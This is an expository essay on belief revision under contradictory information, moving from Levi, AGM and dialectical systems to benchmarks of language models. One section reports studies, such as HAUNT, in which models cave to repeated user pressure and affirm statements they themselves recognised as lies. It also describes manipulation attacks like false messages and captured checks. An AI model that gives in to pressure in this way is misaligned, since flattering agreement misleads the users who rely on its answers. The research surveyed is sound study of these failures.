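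The reasoner must then give something up, which Levi called coerced contraction. It may give up the old belief, the new one, or both while it inquires further. AGM revision allows only the first option. For Levi, the choice depends on informational value, which includes explanatory power and simplicity. Arló-Costa and Levi, in *A Complete Characterization of a Notion of Contraction Based on Information-Value*, define a contraction operation designed to lose as little of this value as possible. If the port's rule covers thousands of containers, giving it up probably loses more informational value than doubting one inspection record.

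Levi also allowed a reasoner to give up a belief that nothing contradicts, in order to give a promising rival theory a fair hearing. Giving up a belief cannot introduce an error. The reasoner loses only information, and what it learns from the inquiry may make up for that. Giving up a belief seems odd when the reasoner is certain of it, since the inquiry might lead it to accept what it now regards as false. Levi answered that a reasoner should try to avoid error in its next change of belief without worrying about later changes, because otherwise it could never justify giving up any belief.

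Levi also held that suspending judgement is always possible. If an inspector believes that a container is safe and a caller believes that it is not, both can set aside the disputed belief and investigate from the beliefs they share. Levi used this point against Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who on his reading held that rival theories may have no common ground for comparing them. He replied that denying that people can always return to shared beliefs blocks the path of inquiry, which Peirce had warned philosophers never to do.

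Olsson found a difficulty in this account. For Levi, a possibility is serious if it is consistent with everything the reasoner believes. Nothing is consistent with an inconsistent belief set, so a reasoner with inconsistent beliefs can no longer tell which possibilities to take seriously. It therefore has no basis for any inquiry, including one into how to remove the inconsistency. Gärdenfors called inconsistency "epistemic hell", and Olsson later called it "the ultimate roadblock of inquiry".

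Levi changed his theory in response, and from 2003 he held that a reasoner escapes inconsistency by routine rather than deliberation. The port could adopt such a routine in advance and stop using a sentence and its negation whenever the store contains both. A clerk can follow this rule without knowing which possibilities are serious.

The reply works better for suspending judgement than for choosing a side. To choose well, the port has to weigh the evidence in the particular case, and Olsson argues that it can't do this while its beliefs are inconsistent. A routine that suspends judgement on both sides only has to make the port's beliefs consistent again, so that it can deliberate as usual. Even this routine needs a belief base, or at least a record of which message arrived last, because an inconsistent belief set does not show where the conflict lies.

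Otávio Bueno suggested instead that Levi make room for inconsistent beliefs, which would suit a port that already reasons paraconsistently. *A Peircean Approach to Programs for Routine Expansion of Belief* (2021) argues that Levi's handling of these inconsistencies conflicts with Peirce's criticism of unscientific ways to settle opinion. It disputes Levi's view of when a reasoner should question the reliability of a source it had decided to trust.

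### Recording the open question

Levi wrote a good deal about commitments to inquire, but his formal theory omits them. It represents a reasoner by its beliefs and a measure of their informational value. In *On the Role of the Research Agenda in Epistemic Change*, Olsson and Westlund (2006) argue that no theory of this kind can distinguish rational changes of belief from irrational ones.

In one of their examples, you are sure that Peter is on the other side of the globe, and then you see him walk into his office. If you care where Peter is, you have to investigate urgently. A ranking of beliefs by entrenchment cannot record this need. In another example, you believe that a lottery is fair and learn that the organiser's wife has won the top prize. Her win is consistent with a fair lottery, but it is reasonable to drop your belief, provided you now treat the lottery's fairness as an open question.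 Dropping the belief without further thought would be irrational unless you had lost interest in whether the lottery was fair.

The same goes for keeping a theory by adding an assumption. An astronomer may add an epicycle to make a planetary theory fit the observations, provided they commit to looking for independent evidence of it. The port could keep its rule by assuming that somebody damaged the container after the inspection, but then it should check for damage.

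Olsson and Westlund therefore describe the reasoner's state by three things: its belief set K, its entrenchment ordering E and its research agenda A, which is a set of questions. They identify a question with the set of its possible answers, and require two things of it:

- K implies that exactly one of the answers is true.
- K does not narrow the choice to only some of the answers.

After suspending judgement, the port can put this question on its agenda:

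- The container was inspected and is safe. (The message is wrong.)
- It was inspected and is not safe. (The rule is wrong.)
- It was not inspected and is not safe. (The record is wrong.)

Suppose the port opens the container and finds that it is not safe. Olsson and Westlund first consider a rule that removes a question only when the new belief is one of its answers. "Not safe" is not one of the three answers, so this rule would keep them all, even though the port now knows that the first is false. They replace it with a rule that removes every answer the new beliefs exclude. Two answers remain, because the port does not yet know why the container is unsafe. If the inspector's logbook then shows that the inspection took place, only the second answer is left. The question stays on the agenda with this one answer, and Olsson and Westlund call such a question settled. Keeping the question there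 records that the port formed the belief in response to a question and not by chance.

Contraction, by contrast, opens questions. If the port gives up q to consider its rival ¬q, the agenda must gain a question that has both as answers. Contraction can also remove questions. "Who inspected the container?" presupposes that someone did, so the port must drop the question when it stops believing p. But Olsson and Westlund do not let a reasoner simply abandon an inquiry that it opened by giving up a belief.

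Two ports can have the same beliefs after suspending judgement, even though one is waiting for an inspector and the other has stopped investigating. A working system has to store this difference somewhere, even if it belongs to a separate theory of inquiry, as a defender of AGM could argue.

The formal model does not cover contradictory beliefs, the case that motivates it, because its rules for changing the agenda assume consistency. By the definition above, a reasoner with inconsistent beliefs has no open questions, because its beliefs imply every answer to every question and so always narrow the choice. The port therefore has to suspend judgement before it can ask anything. The model also has no way to rank questions, although Olsson and Westlund say that a contradiction should get the highest priority. That seems too blunt for a store in which one contradiction concerns a dangerous cargo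 and another concerns a departure time that is off by a minute.

### Programs that act on a contradiction

Gabbay and Hunter (1991), in *Making inconsistency respectable*, propose that a computer treat a contradiction as a signal to do something. People, they point out, often leave a contradiction in place and follow rules about how to act on it. The action may be external, such as asking the user a question or calling a truth maintenance system. It may also be internal, such as switching some inference rules on and others off. The port could have these two rules:

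- If two departure times for a ship differ by less than five minutes, use the earlier one and correct the entry overnight.
- If two reports disagree about whether a container is safe, hold the container and call an inspector.

Such rules can treat different contradictions differently, and they tell the foreman what to do when the answer to "is it safe?" is both yes and no. But somebody has to write them, and they won't cover kinds of conflict that nobody foresaw.

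Active logic makes the passage of time part of the reasoning. Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Don Perlis developed its first versions around 1990. A program using active logic reasons in numbered steps and can draw conclusions only from its beliefs at the previous step. Beliefs normally carry over from one step to the next, but when the program finds both a sentence and its negation, it carries over neither and records the conflict.

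| Step | What the port believes | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | p, p→q, r | stored |
| 2 | p, p→q, r, q | The program derives q. |
| 3 | p, p→q, r, q, ¬q | The message arrives. |
| 4 | p, p→q, r, q, and a note of the conflict | The program drops the pair but derives q again. |

In this simple version, q returns at step 4 because the program still holds p and p→q, while only the message supports ¬q. The program therefore keeps the old belief unless it does something more, such as treating the premises of q as doubtful too or using the note to start an inquiry.

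Working in steps does not by itself prevent explosion. If the program derived "q or z" from q at step 3, it can combine this with ¬q to derive z at step 4. A designer can avoid this by leaving out the rule of addition, which programs seldom need for practical tasks.

Unlike the other two methods, interactive repair helps the port choose a good question. Programmers use it to find faults in large collections of rules. The program lists the possible repairs, picks a sentence that some of them imply and others contradict, and asks the user whether it is true. The answer eliminates every repair that implied the opposite. If each question eliminates half the remaining repairs, ten questions are enough for a thousand repairs, whereas testing them one at a time could take hundreds of tests.

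When some repairs are more probable than others, splitting the candidates evenly by number is no longer the quickest method on average. Suppose the port estimates a probability of 0.7 that the message is wrong, 0.2 that the rule is wrong and 0.1 that the record is wrong. If it first asks whether the container is safe, a "yes" identifies the error immediately, and it needs 1.3 questions on average. If it first asks whether the inspection took place, only a "no" identifies the error immediately, and the average is 1.9. These figures assume that the user always answers correctly and that every question takes the same effort. If the port's probabilities are badly wrong, an even split is safer because it limits the number of questions whichever repair is right.

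### Contradictions and counterexamples

An inquiry can show only that something is wrong, or it can also show how to fix it. Andrews and San Mauro (2025), in *Comparing Dialectical Systems*, study this difference in a mathematical model that Roberto Magari introduced in the 1970s to describe how mathematicians arrive at their theories. A dialectical system adopts sentences one by one from a fixed list and gradually works out their consequences. The earlier a sentence comes, the more entrenched it is. When a problem turns up, the system finds the shortest initial part of the list that produces it and deals with the last sentence in that part:

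- If the problem is a contradiction, the system removes the sentence.
- If the problem is a counterexample, the system replaces the sentence with another. The number 2 is a counterexample to "all prime numbers are odd", so the system might adopt "all prime numbers greater than 2 are odd".

It then adopts the later sentences again, one at a time.

Suppose the port's list is ¬q, p, p→q, r, and the port notices the conflict only after adopting all four sentences. It goes back to the first three, removes the rule p→q, and adopts r again. If it has found a counterexample, such as an inspected container with a cracked valve, it can replace the rule with "inspected containers with sound valves are safe". If the port later derives a contradiction from ¬q and p alone, it removes p and tries adopting the original rule again.

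Researchers compare these systems by the sets of beliefs they can eventually settle on. Earlier work showed that systems responding only to counterexamples can reach every set that systems responding only to contradictions can reach, and some others. Andrews and San Mauro prove that systems responding to both can reach still more.

Their proof builds a system that uses both responses and ends up with different beliefs from every system that uses only counterexamples. For each of these rivals, it takes a pair of contradictory sentences, removes one because of the contradiction, and waits. If the rival never finds a counterexample that excludes the same sentence, their beliefs remain different. If the rival finds one, the first system removes the other sentence and restores the one it had removed, which the rival can no longer believe.

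Andrews and San Mauro conclude that intelligent agents need both kinds of response. Their theorem supports a narrower claim, because a system that can reach more sets of beliefs does not necessarily reach truer ones, or reach them sooner. By a standard measure of how hard a set is to compute, the three kinds of system are equally powerful. These systems also don't seek evidence as the port does, since the list and the replacements are fixed in advance and the problems turn up as the computation runs. Still, the distinction is useful when the port chooses a question. Asking "Is the container safe?" can at most reveal that the rule failed, while asking "What is wrong with it?" may reveal how to write a better rule.

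### What an answer is worth

Gathering evidence takes money and time, so the port needs a way to tell whether a question is worth asking. Decision theorists calculate the value of information by comparing the average cost of acting now with the average cost of acting after learning the answer.

Suppose the container has a 0.3 chance of being unsafe. Releasing an unsafe container costs 100, holding a safe one costs 20, and the other two outcomes cost nothing. The port can also buy a test for 5 and act on the result.

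| Policy | Cost if unsafe (chance 0.3) | Cost if safe (chance 0.7) | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Hold | 0 | 20 | 14 |
| Perfect test | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Test that is wrong 10 per cent of the time | 15 | 7 | 9.4 |

The figures in the last row include the test's price of 5. An unsafe container passes the test one time in ten, which adds an average of 10, and a safe one fails one time in ten, which adds an average of 2.

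Without a test, the port should hold the container, at an average cost of 14. A perfect test removes this cost, so it is worth up to 14. The imperfect test leaves an average cost of 4.4 from its mistakes, so it is worth up to 9.6. These figures assume that nobody has tampered with the test.

One can object that the port holds only a record, a rule and a message, so it has to get the probability of 0.3 from somewhere else, such as how often similar warnings have been correct. But it may not need a precise figure, because with these costs, buying the imperfect test is better than releasing or holding the container without testing whenever the chance that it is unsafe is between about 8 and 46 per cent. Levi thought that a reasoner should often work with a range of probabilities like this and not pretend to have a single one.

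Outside that range, the port should not buy the test. If the chance of danger were 1 per cent, releasing the container would cost 1 on average, less than the price of the test. For most small contradictions in a large store of beliefs, it is probably sensible to do nothing until somebody needs the disputed fact.

### When to stop, and when action cannot wait

The same calculation shows when to stop testing. If the imperfect test finds the container safe, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 30 per cent to about 4.5 per cent, so releasing it now carries an expected loss of about 4.5. Even a perfect second test could not save more than that, so it is not worth buying at a price of 5. If tests cost only 1, a second imperfect one would be worthwhile.

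If the first test finds the container unsafe, the chance that it is unsafe rises to about 79 per cent, and the port should hold it. One more test of the same kind is then worth nothing, even if it is free, because a safe result would only cancel out the first and return the chance to 30 per cent, at which the port still holds the container. Only a run of safe results could change the decision. A port that keeps testing because it is uncertain may be paying for tests that make no difference to what it does.

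The port cannot wait until it is sure that no contradictions remain, because the search for them may never end. Andrews and San Mauro note that there is also no general way to decide whether a dialectical system that replaces sentences will settle or keep replacing one of them forever. So the port needs its own limit, such as a budget or deadline, and a rule for what to do if it reaches that limit without an answer. It doesn't have to believe either side at that point, and can hold the container while still suspending judgement about q.

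An inquiry can resume after it has stopped. Levi held that people can be completely certain of their current beliefs and still be ready to change them when new evidence arrives. Once the port has accepted that the container is safe, it acts on that belief without hesitation, but it can reopen the inquiry if it receives another report of a leak.

Sometimes the port has to act before it can get an answer. If Thursday's ship sails in an hour and a test takes a day, the port has to choose between 30 and 14, so it holds the container. It can do this without believing that the container is unsafe. Peirce wrote in one passage that action needs belief without reservation, because doubt can only paralyse it. Levi first took this to mean that action has a different standard from inquiry, but he later found that reading implausible. He thought a reasoner should use the same standard for both. If the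 port takes both q and ¬q seriously when it investigates, it should also allow for both when it acts, as the calculation does.

The best action depends on the size of the possible losses. If the container contained urgently needed medicine and holding a safe container caused a loss of 60, the average loss would be 42 for holding and 30 for releasing. The port should then release the container, even though it still doesn't know whether the container is safe. It can keep the question open, send the disputed report with the shipment and ask the next port to test the container.

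## How language models handle contradictory information

The port could give its records to a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue any text it receives, one word or part of a word at a time. Such a model has no list of stored sentences, no entrenchment ordering and no selection function, so researchers must decide what counts as a belief before they can study whether the model revises its beliefs rationally.

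### What counts as a belief

The simplest way to measure whether a model has updated a belief is to check whether its answer to a question changes. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) uses this measure, and acknowledges that it ignores the probabilities behind the output. Suppose the chance that a model answers "safe" falls from 95 to 55 per cent. Its most likely answer is still "safe", so the measure records no update. A much smaller fall, from 51 to 49 per cent, would count as an update because the most likely answer changes.

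Language models' answers also vary without new information. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence struggles to consistently evaluate scientific facts*, describes research in which an AI system often gave completely different answers to exactly the same question. An experimenter who asks a question only once before and once after giving a model new information may mistake this variation for revision.

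*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) also measures behaviour, meaning which of several available actions the model chooses. A model's actions can contradict its answers. For example, a port's assistant might answer that the container is not safe and then book it onto Thursday's ship.

Other researchers look at probabilities and compare them with Bayes' theorem, which determines how evidence should change them:

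new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

For example, when the port's imperfect test reports danger, the odds that the container is unsafe rise ninefold, from 3:7 to 27:7, which gives the earlier figure of 79 per cent. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* compared models from five families and found that the larger and more capable ones followed this rule more closely. These models had completed only the first stage of training and had not yet been taught to hold conversations, so the result may not apply to the assistants that people use.

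A third candidate is the context, the text that the model receives along with a question, such as instructions, documents and the conversation so far. The context resembles a belief base because each sentence in it was put there separately. But the model may not rely on everything in its context, and a retracted sentence usually stays there along with its retraction.

DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?* also raises the question of whether these models have proper beliefs, but the experiments don't require an answer. If the port uses a model to decide which containers to load, it needs to know how contradictory messages affect the model's answers and actions, whether or not the underlying state counts as a belief.

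### Two kinds of conflict

In the container example, the record, the rule and the message are all in the context, and the model's training contained nothing about this container. Here an experimenter can stipulate which messages are true and have a program compute the right answer. When a user describes a scene that does not exist in a famous film, the context instead contradicts what the model learned in training. The model has to weigh the user's claim against learned information that it cannot look up, and either could be wrong or out of date.

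*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research found models struggle to resolve this second kind of conflict. Changing one fact can also affect others that depend on it. For example, giving up the inspection record affects the belief that the container is safe.

A model that searches for documents before answering can face both kinds of conflict at once, or neither. Its answer may depend on which article it reads, as with some of the FEVEROUS claims. If the search returns only one of two conflicting articles, there is no contradiction to handle unless that article conflicts with what the model learned in training.

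### Testing models against the AGM postulates

*AGM-Bench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests conflicts within the context. Its 2,400 artificial scenarios have controlled logical complexity and cover six postulates for single revisions, as well as Darwiche and Pearl's postulates for sequences of revisions. All seven models tested usually accepted the new information (Success) and avoided contradicting themselves (Consistency). But they systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation, which the researchers describe as minimal change and the stability of unrelated beliefs.

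These glosses differ from what AGM requires. Inclusion limits only which beliefs a reasoner adds, not which it gives up. Port staff would violate it if they learned that a container's seal is intact and concluded that the container is safe, when none of their earlier beliefs connected the two. Inclusion sets no limit when the new information contradicts the old beliefs.

AGM also allows a port to discard a container's arrival date when it is told that the container is not safe, so a test that penalises this requires more than AGM does. The requirement is still sensible, because a port needs its arrival dates even after someone reports a leak.

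Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, holds that AGM describes rational revision, so real cases that break its postulates are irrational. On this view, every mark lost on a faithful AGM test reflects an error. Someone who accepts Lin's three-composers counterexample to Vacuity would deny that violating that postulate is always a mistake.

The high rate of Success also warrants some caution. Accepting a message is good only when the message is credible, and a short artificial scenario presumably contains little reason to doubt it.

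The models did worse on sequences of messages. They often kept information that a later message had retracted ("belief inertia") and dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect ("collateral damage"). o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to work through a problem before answering, did better on a single revision but got worse faster than ordinary chat models as revisions accumulated. Both came out in early 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

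A model that changes its answers more readily may keep fewer retracted claims but lose more sound ones, so reducing inertia may increase collateral damage. *Belief Revision* (2024) introduces Belief-R, an early benchmark that measures the two separately. It has about 2,000 problems, some in which a new premise should change the conclusion and some in which it should not. The main score averages a model's accuracy on the two kinds. A model that always makes the change scores 50 per cent, because it gets every problem of the second kind wrong.

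Later tests change the premises more directly. In the 2025 benchmark *ReviseQA*, Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona add or remove facts and rules at each turn of a conversation and ask the model to reassess its conclusion. They report that models often fail to stay logically consistent. In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) asks for a conclusion, makes one small edit to the premises and asks again.

On 30 such problems, the small model Qwen3-1.7B answered two thirds correctly before the edit and 47 per cent after it. Where the correct answer had changed, it kept its old answer 60 per cent of the time. The larger Qwen3-4B did no better, scoring 65 per cent before the edit and 45 per cent after it, and it kept its old answer just as often. *DeltaLogic* also reports that Phi-4-mini-instruct, another small model, fell only from 95 to 85 per cent. Thirty problems is a small sample, and all these models are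 far smaller than the leading ones, so the results are more useful for understanding the test than for judging language models in general.

It is also hard to tell whether a model that keeps its old answer has failed to revise its beliefs or failed to work out what follows from the new premises. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process*, by Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, makes this criticism of tests that score consistency on problems with known answers. A fall in accuracy after the edit is better evidence of a failure to revise than a low score, but only if the edited problems are as easy as the originals.

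### Keeping, changing and ignoring

Xu and colleagues reduce this difficulty by giving the model a short list of possible answers and computing which ones remain possible after every message. Their benchmark, BeliefTrack, has two tasks. In Circuit Diagnosis, the model reads instrument measurements and lists the faults that could explain them. In Rule Discovery, it sees triples of numbers, each labeled YES or NO for whether it fits a hidden rule, and lists the rules that are still possible.

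Suppose there are only two candidates, "the numbers ascend" and "their sum is greater than 10". The triple 3, 8, 1 gets a YES. Its numbers do not ascend, so only the second rule remains. BeliefTrack then looks for three kinds of failure:

- Failed Stay: another triple, say 9, 7, 2 with a YES, adds nothing new, but the model changes its list anyway.
- Failed Update: a correction changes the first label from YES to NO. The sum rule is now impossible and the ascending rule is possible again, but the model does not make the switch.
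- Failed Isolation: the evidence stays the same and somebody adds an irrelevant remark, such as an appeal to authority. The model's list was correct without the remark and is wrong with it.

The second test requires the model to bring back a candidate it had ruled out. A truth maintenance system does this by recording why it ruled the candidate out, whereas a language model has to find the reason again in the conversation.

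The table shows percentage failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B, a medium-sized open model. The first three columns of figures are for Rule Discovery, and the last three are for Circuit Diagnosis.

| Version of the model | Stay | Update | Isolation | Stay | Update | Isolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 47.0 | 60.0 | 83.7 | 43.2 | 62.7 | 95.4 |
| With written instructions | 49.0 | 69.0 | 81.4 | 47.4 | 63.5 | 81.4 |
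| Trained on Rule Discovery | 6.0 | 8.0 | 18.6 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 34.9 |
| Trained on Circuit Diagnosis | 31.0 | 34.0 | 41.9 | 12.1 | 15.9 | 16.3 |

These rates are high partly because Xu and colleagues run each problem several times and count it as failed if any run fails. With three independent runs per problem, a 20% failure rate per run would make about half the problems count as failed. The isolation figures for this model also come from only 43 problems per task.

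The written instructions were to keep track of the valid evidence, ignore everything else and restore candidates after a correction. They made four of the six rates worse. Training worked much better. The model produced several answers to each problem, a program scored them, and the training made high-scoring answers more likely. The score was the number of candidates on both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number on at least one of the lists. For example, if there were two correct candidates and the model listed both plus a wrong one, it scored two thirds.

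The benefit carried over to the task the model had not trained on, and to irrelevant remarks, which neither training set contained. Before training, the older and smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed at least 97 per cent of the problems in every test. After training on Rule Discovery, it failed none of the Stay problems and 2 per cent of the Update problems in that task. Scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge barely changed.

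The untrained models drifted from a correct list more often as they read more redundant evidence, and they failed to act on a correction more often the later it arrived. An AGM reasoner has neither weakness, because repeating a message it already believes doesn't change its beliefs, and its belief set doesn't record how old a belief is.

Xu and colleagues also asked the models to rank all the candidates. After a correction, the restored candidate often stayed low in the ranking, so the problem was not just in the final answer. But sometimes a model ranked a correct candidate first and left it off its list. It is unclear whether the ranking or the list should count as the model's belief, and a test that uses only one can miss a failure that the other would show.

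A further experiment located part of the difference inside the model. A language model represents the text as a long list of numbers at each step of its computation. The researchers took cases that the original model got wrong and the trained model got right, and averaged the difference between the two models' numbers. Adding this average to the original model's numbers, with no further training, reduced failure rates by 46.1 per cent on average. Training reduced them by 70.9 per cent.

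Larger models have similar trouble, at least when irrelevant remarks are present. In a pilot study of 135 Rule Discovery problems with such remarks, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 all made substantial errors.

However, BeliefTrack makes the task easier by labeling each correction as a correction, so the model never has to decide which of two conflicting reports to trust. Xu and colleagues also define in advance what counts as irrelevant, but outside the test, an appeal to authority is sometimes good evidence. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters too much may stop responding to legitimate corrections. Filters for AGM reasoners have the same problem.

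### False claims and persistent users

Conflicts with a model's training have no such labels. In a University of Arizona study published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, researchers made 100 false statements to seven models and repeated them up to 50 times in the same conversation. Digital Trends reports that GPT-3.5 affirmed false statements in 12.3 per cent of interactions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08 per cent, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in less than 1 per cent. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 statements at first but agreed with 18 after 50 repetitions.

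Argument affected the models differently from repetition. Most resisted fairly well when the researchers became more argumentative, but DeepSeek-R1's rate of agreement rose from 1 to 22.2 per cent. Some of the increase may not reflect real agreement, since the model was often sarcastic and the researchers could not always classify its answers.

Some models also switched between accepting and rejecting the same statement, which the researchers call reverberation. When the models got a chance to reconsider their errors, four of the seven corrected all of them, while GPT-3.5 corrected 32 per cent.

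The newest of the seven models came out in January 2025, and GPT-3.5 is several generations behind what its maker now offers, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The finding about obscure subjects may be more durable. According to Kelley's *Study*, the university's own account, all seven models were more susceptible on obscure topics, which suggests that more training data on a topic makes a model more resistant. If so, resistance to falsehoods about famous facts would do little to protect the port, because its container is about as obscure as a subject can be and the training data contain nothing to contradict a lie about it.

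Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, tested somewhat newer models with a method called HAUNT. Stuff (2026) carries a summary by the researchers, who report that the Association for Computational Linguistics accepted the work for its 2026 meeting. HAUNT uses 1,000 films and 1,000 novels, and has three steps:

1. The model writes two true statements and two lies about each work.
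2. In a separate conversation, without seeing the labels, it judges whether such statements are true, with "I don't know" as a permitted answer.
3. In another conversation, a user describes two favourite scenes, which are the model's own two lies.

Before developing this method, the researchers tried a simpler one. They asked the model about "the scene with the Hitler reference" in each film, and if it did not confirm that there was one, they insisted that there was. The table gives the results for films as percentages.

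| Model | Judged its own statements correctly | Confirmed a Hitler scene, first question | Confirmed it after either question | Agreed with its own lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93.4 | 7.8 | 9.2 | very few |
| Grok 4 | 97.1 | 34.1 | 39.3 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 98.9 | 46.1 | 67.9 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 50.0 | 55.7 | 58.7 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 91.7 | 58.5 | 77.3 | 64.6 |

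About 11.6 per cent of the films mention Hitler, so some of the confirmations were correct. Claude confirmed a smaller share, so it must also have missed some references.

Models sometimes accepted falsehoods they could recognise. Gemini judged its own statements slightly better than Claude did, but it agreed with well over half of its lies when a user repeated them. Models had correctly rejected most of the lies they accepted in the second step. Resistance also depended on the kind of pressure. GPT-5 confirmed more Hitler scenes than Gemini but accepted far fewer of its own lies, so the ranking on one test would not predict the ranking on the other. Newer versions were not always better. GPT-5 confirmed a Hitler scene in 67.9 per cent of films after either question, compared with 55.2 per cent for GPT-4o.

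Dutta and colleagues note that they do not check the statements against the films, so when a model labels something a lie and later affirms that it happened, they cannot tell whether it gave in or corrected an earlier mistake. For well-known films, where the models agreed closely about what was true, giving in is much more likely. All five models now have successors, and these figures do not show whether the successors resist better.

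Smaller models appear particularly easy to persuade. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested persuasive strategies on six models over several turns, using questions about facts, medicine and social bias. The smallest model, Llama 3.2-3B, was extremely compliant.

Giving in is a fault only when the user has supplied no good reason, so researchers need to separate revision from drift. *BeliefShift* (2026) proposes a measure, the Evidence Sensitivity Index, that distinguishes changes caused by outside evidence from those caused by the model's own bias. The Arizona repetitions are a clear case, because a person who repeats a claim fifty times adds no evidence after the first. The HAUNT scenes are less clear. Someone who describes a favourite scene has probably watched the film, and if the film is obscure, it could be sensible for the model to trust them over its own patchy memory, but not when the model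 itself made the scene up.

A language model's beliefs can shift even when nobody is trying to persuade it. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* distinguishes deliberate persuasion by another agent from what a model picks up while reading or doing research. In the second case, a filter may have no claim to reject, because no single sentence contradicts what the model would have answered before.

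### How the formal strategies compare

A model that accepts a new statement and adjusts its answers behaves roughly like an AGM reasoner, and the high rates of Success and Consistency in AGM-Bench support this. The resemblance is limited because AGM works with sentences and everything they imply, while a model answers one question at a time and may never draw a conclusion that follows from two of its answers. Its answers on a test can all be consistent even if its answers to questions outside the test would conflict.

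Camargo points out that AGM also leaves out what becomes true because of the revision itself. After a correction, the port's belief set contains ¬q but nothing about having just received the correction. A language model's context contains the claim, who made it, and how often they insisted. The model can use this information to judge sources, but it also makes it possible for pressure to sway the model.

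Language models' resistance to false claims looks more like screened or credibility-limited revision, with well-known facts serving as core beliefs. But in those theories, rejecting a message leaves the reasoner unchanged. A language model that rejects a claim still has it in context when it reads the next one, so repeating a claim 50 times can work even when stating it once did not. Reverberation also has no counterpart in a theory that treats a message as either credible or not.

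Language models also behave somewhat like reasoners that use source-based trust. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* reports that models are likely to pass on false medical claims when they appear in a normally trustworthy source, such as a doctor's note, and in a convincingly authoritative voice. Hunter's reasoner bases its trust on what a source knows about, whereas a model that responds to an authoritative voice can be fooled by anyone who can imitate one. Appeals to authority were also the most damaging kind of irrelevant remark in BeliefTrack.

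The HAUNT results fit the idea of fragmented belief better than any theory of revision. Gemini rejected a scene when checking facts and praised it when chatting about films. Each answer makes sense in its own situation, as Andy's two views of Charing Cross Road did. Unlike a method based on maximal consistent subsets, the model isn't guaranteed to have consistent fragments or to combine them when they don't conflict.

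Paraconsistent logic has the weakest counterpart in language models. A language model can read both q and ¬q without asserting that the harbour master is a spy, but only because it does not search for proofs. It has no rule of inference that blocks the conclusion. A model that alternates between "safe" and "not safe" has also not recorded the conflict, as Belnap's value B would. The port would get one confident answer or the other, depending on when it asked, and would not learn that there was a conflict to investigate.

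Suspending judgement on disputed claims is also easy to confuse with abstaining on everything. In Dhanda's test, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, abstained on nearly every problem. An evidence-seeking port suspends judgement only on the disputed sentences and keeps the arrival date. A model that always abstains is no better placed to ask a useful question than one that never does.

Seeking evidence helps a model resolve a contradiction only if it then updates its beliefs. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* tested this with Twenty Questions, a game in which a player identifies a hidden object by asking questions. The paper tracked the probability that a model gave to the right object after each turn, and found that recent Qwen3 models struggled to update their beliefs. Such a model could gather good evidence about a contradiction and still barely change its conclusion.

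A designer can relieve the model of some of this work by keeping its beliefs in a separate store. Proposals of this kind include the agent memory that rechecks everything depending on a changed source and the research system that marks claims as contested. The theories of revision then apply directly to the store. But the model still has to turn each message into an entry, and if it enters the same claim in two wordings, deleting one leaves the other in place. The old conversation may also remain in the model's context, causing it to repeat a belief that has already been removed from the store.

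## What the same attacks do to each strategy

Someone who controls messages can lie, send contradictions in bulk, or tell only convenient truths, and someone who controls checks can falsify their results. The table runs these four attacks on the port:

- False message: the container is safe, but the manipulator reports ¬q.
- Flood: the manipulator sends both r and ¬r. The port also holds r→s, "if the container arrived on Tuesday, storage fees start on Friday".
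- Captured check: the port has received ¬q, but the manipulator controls the test, which reports "safe" whatever the container's condition.
- Selective truth: nobody inspected the container, which is safe anyway, and the manipulator truthfully reports ¬p.

"T" marks a theorem, which holds for every store and every message that does not contradict itself. "I" marks an illustration, which depends on the port's particular beliefs or costs. "The filter" refers to credibility-limited revision.

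| Strategy | False message | Flood | Captured check | Selective truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGM revision | believes ¬q (T) | believes whichever of r and ¬r came last (T) | believes q (T) | loses q (I) |
| Filter | believes ¬q only if it is credible (T) | believes the last credible one (T) | believes q if the test is credible (T) | loses q if ¬p is credible (I) |
| Cautious inference | loses q (T), does not adopt ¬q (I) | loses r (T) and s (I) | believes neither q nor ¬q (T) | loses q (I) |
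| Minimally inconsistent LP | asserts ¬q (T), loses the derived q (I) | asserts r and ¬r (T), loses s (I) | asserts q and ¬q (T) | loses q (I) |
| Evidence-seeking | pays 5 for a test (I) | pays 5 for each alarm it tests (I) | releases the container, average cost 35 (I) | pays 5 for a test (I) |

### One false message

The AGM port accepts the lie because the Success postulate requires it to accept any new input. The filter blocks the lie only if ¬q is not on the list of credible sentences.

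Under cautious inference, one caller can make the port stop believing q, however much evidence supports it, but no number of further messages can make the port believe ¬q. Any message that does not contradict itself belongs to at least one maximal consistent subset, and that subset cannot imply the opposite, so a single message of ¬q is enough to block q. But the port never deletes p and p→q, so some maximal consistent subset always contains both and implies q.

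Minimally inconsistent LP loses more conclusions than its reputation for tolerance suggests. A foreman who asks whether the container is safe gets a plain "no" unless the clerk stored q separately.

The evidence-seeking port pays for a test. If the container is safe, the lie costs the port 7 on average: the price of the test plus the expected loss from a one-in-ten chance of wrongly holding the container. Testing also delays the container, which may be all the manipulator wanted.

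If the port has no beliefs about a subject, a lie about that subject contradicts nothing, so it doesn't trigger a test. Only a filter that already treats the lie as not credible keeps it out.

### Floods of contradictions

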